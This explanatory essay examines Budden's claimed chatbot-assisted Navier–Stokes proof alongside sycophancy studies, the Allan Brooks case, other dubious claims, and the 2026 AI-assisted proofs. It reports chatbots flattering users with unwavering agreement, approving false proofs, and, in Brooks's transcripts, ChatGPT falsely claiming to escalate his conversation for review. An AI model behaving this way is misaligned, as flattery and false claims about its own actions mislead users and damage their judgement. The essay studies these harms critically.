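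In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people work on a modified rule-discovery task with AI helpers that gave different kinds of feedback. An ordinary language model hindered discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. When the examples came from the true rule, regardless of the participant's guess, people discovered the rule five times as often.

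These experiments make the third step believable, but they don't show that it happened to Budden, because an average over hundreds of people can't show what influenced any one person. The experimental conversations were also short and the participants had little to lose, whereas Budden had technical training, money at stake and experts contradicting him in public.

Careful reasoning doesn't fully protect users either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who updates every belief exactly as probability theory requires. The user expresses a view, the chatbot replies with information, and the user updates and speaks again. With a sycophantic chatbot, some of these ideal users became very confident of something false. This still happened when the chatbot could state only true facts, and when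 the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic.

A chatbot's statements can mislead even when they are true. Suppose every step in a correct proof is sound, and so are 95% of the steps in a typical incorrect one. An author repeatedly asks a chatbot which parts of a long proof are sound, and each time it picks another sound step and correctly explains why it is sound.

If the author believes that the chatbot picks steps at random, each reply is slight evidence for the proof. A random step is certain to be sound if the proof is right and has a 95% chance of being sound if the proof is wrong, so each reply multiplies the odds that the proof is right by 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. After 100 replies, the odds have grown by a factor of about 169. A proof that started with one chance in 1,000 of being right now seems to have a 14% chance, and after 200 replies it seems to have a 97% chance.

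Every reply was true and the author's arithmetic was correct, but the author misjudged how the chatbot selected what to report. A chatbot that mentions only sound steps can find plenty of them even in a wrong proof. Its replies are therefore equally likely whether the proof is right or wrong, and the chance should have stayed at one in 1,000. Asking for the weakest step would have been a better test, but only if the chatbot could identify it.

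### Other explanations for his confidence

On the thread that Freeman started, Mirek Olšák described a quite different view of Budden's motives. He said the "common belief" was that Budden was nowhere near a solution and was using bold claims to draw attention to his new start-up. Olšák was reporting what other people thought and gave no evidence for it.

If Budden wanted only attention, we would expect him to make dramatic claims, raise the stakes in public and do little work in private. The announcement and the bet fit that explanation. The file he shared privately with Elliot Glazer also fits somewhat, because Budden told his followers on X about it. His struggle with Lean fits less well. A screenshot full of errors is a poor advertisement for an AI company, and he reportedly described his only working file as basic results. A long prose argument would also have left people unsure for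 longer than code that a stranger can test in minutes.

Publicity could still have been one of his motives. Founders often promote things they sincerely believe, and a large audience is a reason to announce early regardless of what a chatbot has said. But publicity could explain the announcement even if Budden had no real confidence in his proof, in which case a chatbot's agreement would not have made him confident.

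People can be overconfident without a publicity plan or a chatbot, and they made doubtful claims about famous problems long before language models could encourage them. In the forum discussion he opened about standards, Rute recalled a serious advice post by Richard Lipton for people who claim to have settled whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. Timothy Chow mentioned Gordeev and Haeusler, whose claim to have proved that NP equals PSPACE predates ChatGPT by years. Most experts believe these two classes of computing problems are different. Chow expected the proof to be wrong, but he thought Haeusler seemed serious about formalising it in Lean and might accept defeat if Lean rejected it.

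Overconfidence accounts for most of Budden's public behaviour. Overconfident people are likely to set deadlines too early, treat the remaining work as routine and be surprised by how long it takes. Budden promised a full proof soon after his first release, spoke of writing all the code at the last minute, and then got stuck on errors. ChatGPT may still have contributed, since its agreement could have turned mild overconfidence into a $10,000 bet. But we can't tell from his behaviour whether this happened, because it would have looked much the same without the chatbot's agreement.

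The bet gave Budden a reason to continue, because giving up would have cost him money and embarrassed him in front of everyone who had followed the wager. This explains his persistence better than it explains his original confidence, which he presumably needed to bet at all. It also explains his persistence in December better than in January, when he still meant to finish even though he had lost the bet by the end of 31 December. By then he had little financial reason to go on, though he still had his reputation to protect.

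If chatbot agreement was the main cause of Budden's confidence, he would probably trust the mathematics and treat the errors Lean reported as translation problems. His complaint that he was fighting Mathlib and not language models fits that explanation, but it would fit equally well if he had convinced himself without any help.

That complaint is also the closest Budden came to a reply, and it was partly justified, since a change in Mathlib had caused some of his trouble. Olšák sympathised, but added that a system smart enough to solve a Millennium problem should be able to handle Lean too. This is a fair objection to the idea that an AI had already done the hard part, but it doesn't apply if Budden believed he had found the main argument himself.

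Budden also deserves credit for choosing tests that ChatGPT's approval could not satisfy. He offered Lean code and bet on a paper that the Clay Mathematics Institute would have to recognise, and he isn't known to have asked anyone to accept a chatbot's verdict. These choices suggest he didn't think ChatGPT's approval settled the matter, although he may have made them because ChatGPT had made him sure he would pass. He has made no known statement about whether ChatGPT affected his confidence.

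Buzzard wrote in Rute's discussion that cranks wouldn't read any guidance and were "just going to believe the LLM", which he said its makers had taught to be sycophantic. He didn't name Budden. Patrick Stevens suggested that people paste the Lean community's guide for would-be provers into their chatbot, and he suspected that GPT-5.2 Thinking would then recognise how much work remained. He hadn't reported testing this. If he was right, a version of the model that Budden reportedly used could have lowered his confidence, given different instructions.

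### Three comparable cases

Budden's case lacks chat transcripts, but they exist for Allan Brooks. Over 21 days in 2025, conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that Brooks was 47 and had no history of mental illness. Brooks let Steven Adler, who had spent four years at OpenAI, study the transcripts, which cover roughly a month and contain more than a million words.

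Adler ran ChatGPT's messages to Brooks through automatic classifiers that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT to detect replies that might reinforce delusions. The classifiers labelled more than 85% of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. The percentages alone don't prove that the agreement persuaded him. They can include agreement with correct remarks, and classifiers make mistakes. But the transcripts show what Brooks believed at each stage, what ChatGPT replied and what he did next.

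ChatGPT's replies remained unreliable even when Brooks became openly hostile. After he realised that his discoveries were worthless, it kept telling him they were valid. When he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, it said it was escalating the conversation for review, but Adler found that it had no means of doing so.

Brooks told OpenAI that ChatGPT had severely affected him psychologically. His statement and the transcripts provide good evidence for the first three of the four steps in his case. There are no transcripts for Budden, and no such statement. He also knew much more than most people about how language models work, which may have made him more sceptical, though the simulation by Chandra and colleagues suggests that awareness of sycophancy isn't always enough protection.

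The second case involves the Navier–Stokes problem itself. In *Polihronov's Solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Problem*, Polihronov (2025) claims that every permitted initial velocity leads to a flow that stays smooth forever. Besides the approving reviews by ChatGPT and Gemini, the site mentions technical discussions with several smaller versions of ChatGPT. Its supporting documents include an AI-generated executive summary and answers to 60 possible criticisms.

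The central idea is to use scaling to extend known results about small initial velocities to large ones. One standard theorem guarantees smoothness when the flow's energy multiplied by ∫ |∇u|² dx, which measures how sharply the velocity varies, is small enough. The obvious obstacle is that rescaling doesn't change this product. If a flow shrinks to half its size and doubles its speed, its energy halves but the integral doubles. Rescaling therefore can't make a large flow small in the sense the theorem requires.

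Tao records that Alpöge and Buckmaster proved in November 2026 that a flow can break down without external force, so Polihronov's claim is false. If Polihronov describes the reviews accurately, two leading chatbots approved a false solution to the same problem Budden was working on. This makes the second step more plausible in Budden's case, although the models were older than GPT-5.2.

Polihronov's case is weaker evidence for the third step. The site cites a 2022 peer-reviewed article as the source of his mathematical framework, so he had probably developed it before he could have asked ChatGPT about it. The reviews may have strengthened a belief he already held, or he may have published them mainly to persuade other people. Budden isn't known to have published chatbot reviews to persuade people.

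By early 2026, Prothean Systems, a company that offers software licences, had also claimed to have solved the problem. A few months earlier, it had claimed to pass all 400 tests in ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark that had only 120 tasks. For Navier–Stokes, it said its system had established both smoothness and breakdown, which contradict each other unless the breakdown depends on an external force. Its online demonstration moved particles that had no effect on one another, rather than simulating a fluid. In one example, the particles all collapsed towards a single point, which an incompressible fluid can't do.

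A commercial motive is easier to see in Prothean's case than in Budden's, because Prothean made its claim alongside products it wanted to sell, while Budden isn't known to have offered anything for sale on the strength of his proof. No public transcript shows whether a chatbot persuaded anyone at Prothean. The company's errors don't show this either, since people can write nonsense about the equations whether or not they use a chatbot or believe what they write.

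### The label "LLM psychosis"

Jones calls Budden the most prominent recent example of "LLM-induced psychosis". In Learning Library's transcript, he says everyone who looked at the work was convinced of this, and the site's written summary makes the stronger claim that expert mathematicians diagnosed him. The forum discussions don't support either statement. Olšák reported a belief that Budden wanted publicity, Tomas Skrivan thought he sounded like a crank, and Buzzard called the affair a farce. Matthew Coke remarked that someone tackling such a large problem can get lost, misjudge the timing or "fall for delusions", but he didn't apply the label to Budden. People on X may well have used it, but finding an error in a Lean file doesn't qualify anyone to make a psychiatric diagnosis.

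The label "AI psychosis" covers very different things. Jones begins with lawsuits in which families allege that AI induced their relatives to commit violence. He also mentions about a dozen people he knows who can't tell their own expertise from ChatGPT's, though he says they aren't in "full" psychosis and pose no danger to their families. Landymore uses the term for mental health crises with delusions and dangerous breaks with reality. One involved a man who went to hospital several times after ChatGPT convinced him that he could bend time. Using the same label for a hospital patient and an executive with an inflated opinion of his skills can make the executive sound ill.

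Defenders of the label can reply that these cases have something real in common, even if "psychosis" is the wrong name for it. Some people seem to lose much of their ability to correct a belief after long conversations with a chatbot. They may harm their work or families without ever needing emergency care, so counting hospital visits would miss them. That is a good reason to study the problem, but a less alarming name would work just as well.

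Psychiatrists already have a narrower term, the over-valued idea, for a belief held strongly and out of proportion to the evidence, but without the complete fixity of a delusion. Someone with an over-valued idea about a proof might spend months on it and resent criticism, yet admit that a particular objection had some force, whereas someone with a delusion would explain away every objection, however decisive. The boundary between the two is blurred, and being wrong about mathematics doesn't mean that a person has either.

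Jones regards it as a symptom when someone whose peers all disagree insists that he and the AI are right and everyone else is wrong. Budden did persist against nearly unanimous criticism, but he also accepted coaching from Glazer, corrected his use of Lean, described his working file modestly and showed people his errors. He evidently listened to criticism of his code, but it is unknown whether he ever privately doubted the central claim.

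None of this shows that Budden had an "over-valued idea". To apply either term, a clinician would need to talk to him about what he believed, how he responded to contrary evidence, how he was living and sleeping, and whether anything else might explain his behaviour. His posts on X can't replace that conversation. He wrote them for an audience while he had a bet to defend and a company to run, and bravado, jokes and sincere conviction can look the same in a short post. Most of the posts preserved elsewhere survive because critics chose to quote them.

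## Does the AI proof of September 2026 change how Budden's claim should be judged?

Eight months after Budden's last known post about his proof, OpenAI announced that one of its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and checked the solution in Lean. OpenAI proved only some of the things Budden may have been claiming, and it worked in a very different way. Still, the announcement might have made him look ahead of his time to people who remembered the ridicule he faced the previous winter.

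### What OpenAI proved

In OpenAI's example, a smooth external force sets a fluid at rest in motion. Within a finite time, the fluid's speed grows without limit, although its total energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that this establishes alternative C and alternative D, the version in a periodic box. No other solution with the same starting state and force can avoid the breakdown, because a smooth solution is unique for as long as it lasts.

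The flow in the proof is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin thread. An infinite force could easily produce an infinite speed, so the difficulty is to keep the force smooth while the velocity blows up. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain how the proof does this. It starts with a shrinking flow that only approximately obeys the equations, and the mismatch acts like an internal stress that becomes infinite. It then adds rapid pulses that cancel this stress. The pulses can do so because one term in the equations multiplies the velocity by itself. A wave such as sin x averages to zero, but its square averages to one half, so pulses with no net flow can still carry momentum. The small mismatch that remains is smooth, and the proof treats it as the external force.

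None of this contradicts A or B, which allow no force. Without the force, OpenAI's fluid would stay at rest. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved a stronger result in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*: near the breakdown, the force in a construction of this kind can't vanish or be analytic in space. An analytic function's values in any small region determine its values everywhere else. Constant gravity is analytic, for example, so it couldn't drive this vortex to breakdown.

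Many specialists cared more about the case without a force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that "the Clay problem is settled" but that the main problem was not.

That changed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released their proof of breakdown without a force. They took a different route, which Tao says experts had expected to work. They computed an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller sizes, then proved that an exact one lies nearby. Similarly, because 1.414² is slightly less than 2 and 1.415² is slightly more, an exact square root of 2 must lie between 1.414 and 1.415. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the result covers both open space and the periodic box, so A and B are both false.

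If Budden was claiming smoothness, as Freeman understood him to be, he therefore had the wrong answer as well as no proof. If he was claiming breakdown, he had the right answer but deserves little credit for it without an argument. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (2026) that experts widely expected breakdown to be possible, probably even without a force.

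### How OpenAI's system found the proof

OpenAI began work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set groups of agents, which could exchange messages, to work on all the problems still open. The agents used an unreleased model that, according to the company, was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which it already sold. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that solutions stay smooth and others that they can break down.

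The researchers also assigned easier problems. About 100 agents needed roughly 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down without a force. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

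The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on Navier–Stokes alone, roughly 100,000 times as much text as Allan Brooks's entire conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

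OpenAI released a complete Lean project and a paper, which *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) lists at 166 pages. Lei and Ren rewrote the argument in a more readable form and claimed no original mathematics. Their account lets readers judge the proof without relying on the formal statement.

### What Alpöge and Buckmaster did with chatbots

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster released their own proofs of breakdown with a smooth force. The proofs covered the Euler equations and two simpler models, one for fluid seeping through a porous material and one for fluid driven by differences in density. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of the pair's work. OpenAI says that a rumour prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its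 release.

The pair built on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years without AI. The strategy starts with a well-behaved flow and adds an endless series of ever finer ripples, each of which makes the flow more violent near the breakdown time. Each ripple also requires a small correction to the force, and the sum of these corrections has to be smooth.

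An example with invented numbers shows why that is hard. Suppose the ripples at stage k are 10ᵏ times finer than the original flow. Each differentiation then multiplies a correction by about 10ᵏ. If the corrections have size 10⁻³ᵏ, their second derivatives shrink from stage to stage, but their third derivatives stay at about size 1, which makes the total force too rough for the prize problem. The corrections have to shrink faster than any fixed negative power of 10ᵏ, for example like 10 to the power −k², while the ripples stay strong enough to cause a breakdown.

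Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had managed this only with rough forces. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) reports that they and Zheng extended the result to a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened friction, but that force wasn't smooth either. Alpöge and Buckmaster therefore knew which step was missing before they asked a chatbot for help.

Willison says they worked for almost a year, mostly with Claude and with Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, and had their breakthrough on 15 August. According to Quanta Magazine, progress was slow for most of that time, but they had verified the Euler result in Lean by 22 August.

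### How Budden's case compares

| | Budden, December 2025 | Alpöge and Buckmaster, September 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Probably GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly | Unreleased model, about 10,000 agents |
| People steering it | A machine-learning engineer | Two mathematicians, one a specialist in fluid equations | A team of mathematicians and AI researchers |
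| Public at the announcement | Equations and Lean code that didn't compile | Three rough papers on results verified in Lean | A full paper and a complete Lean proof |
| Who checked the formal statement | Forum members, who refuted the one he reportedly planned to use | The two mathematicians, with the result open to others | OpenAI, with the files open to others |

The difference in models is only part of the explanation. Nobody knows how little computing would have been enough, and Alpöge and Buckmaster made substantial progress without thousands of agents. Their expertise helped them choose a promising route and recognise the achievement in a barely readable draft. OpenAI's team gave its system far less mathematical guidance, but the team still chose the intermediate problems and decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes.

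The last row is the least certain, because it isn't clear who outside OpenAI first compared its Lean statement with the official problem. A commenter under Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) only presumed that somebody had. Outsiders at least had a fixed statement and a project that compiled, whereas Budden's readers had to guess which theorem he was trying to prove.

### Was Budden right too early about AI?

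This argument has some merit. In December 2025, traders on Manifold gave Budden a 2% chance. Less than nine months later, an AI system had produced a solution and a Lean proof. Anyone who dismissed Budden merely because they thought AI could never do such a thing had a bad reason.

Budden said that he could prove the result himself, not that AI would soon prove it, so a proof found by someone else in September doesn't make his December claim right. Demis Hassabis has a better claim to foresight, since in January 2025 he reportedly expected a solution within eighteen months. The proof came about two months later than that, from outside DeepMind.

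OpenAI's success makes it slightly more believable that an AI-assisted proof was within reach in 2025, but Alpöge and Buckmaster's experience makes it less believable. If they had worked for almost a year by September, they were probably already using chatbots when Budden made his announcement, and they were making slow progress on easier equations despite knowing far more about the subject than he did.

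No finished proof from Budden has surfaced. In January he blamed Mathlib for the delay, but by September GPT-6 Astra could formalise a proof of this difficulty in 17 hours, so someone with a sound argument who was stuck on the Lean code could have got help. He may have lost interest or be working in private, but formalisation alone no longer convincingly explains the delay.

### Was his method sound?

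Parts of Budden's claim look better now than they did at the time. The successful teams also let models write mathematics that people could hardly read, and used Lean to check it. Buckmaster called one of the September papers "AI slop" and apologised for it. Fortnow observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up properly. An ugly, AI-written draft was therefore not enough reason to reject Budden's claim, and his promise to settle the question with Lean was sensible.

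However, the successful teams ran the check before announcing their results, while Budden announced his first and then tried to make the code work. Alpöge and Buckmaster verified their Euler proof more than two weeks before they released it. They also believed they had a proof for Navier–Stokes with weakened friction, but held that paper back because the Lean verification hadn't finished.

Because OpenAI worked on both sides of the question, the project also didn't depend on guessing the answer correctly. Some groups tried to prove smoothness, which turned out to be false, while others looked for a breakdown. This mattered because models sometimes produce convincing proofs of false statements when a user asks for them. Budden may have explored both possibilities too, but the confirmatory prompts that Jones describes would have been a poor way to discover that he had picked the wrong one.

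The central part of Budden's method also can't be judged, because nobody has described his proof strategy. Using a chatbot to close a known gap in a promising research programme is different from asking it for a whole solution, even if both produce a Lean file.

The November proof is harder to contrast with Budden's claim, because the experts behind it also announced their result while part of the evidence was still private. Faisal reports that its roughly 600,000 lines of Lean assume that a particular flow profile exists, and that the pair had not yet released the numerical certificate for that profile on 21 November. Buckmaster said they couldn't risk waiting. But they identified the missing piece and published a cryptographic hash of the certificate, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file. Readers can't check the mathematics from the hash, but once the certificate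 appears, they can confirm that it is the one the pair had in November. Budden never published a comparable list of what his proof still assumed.
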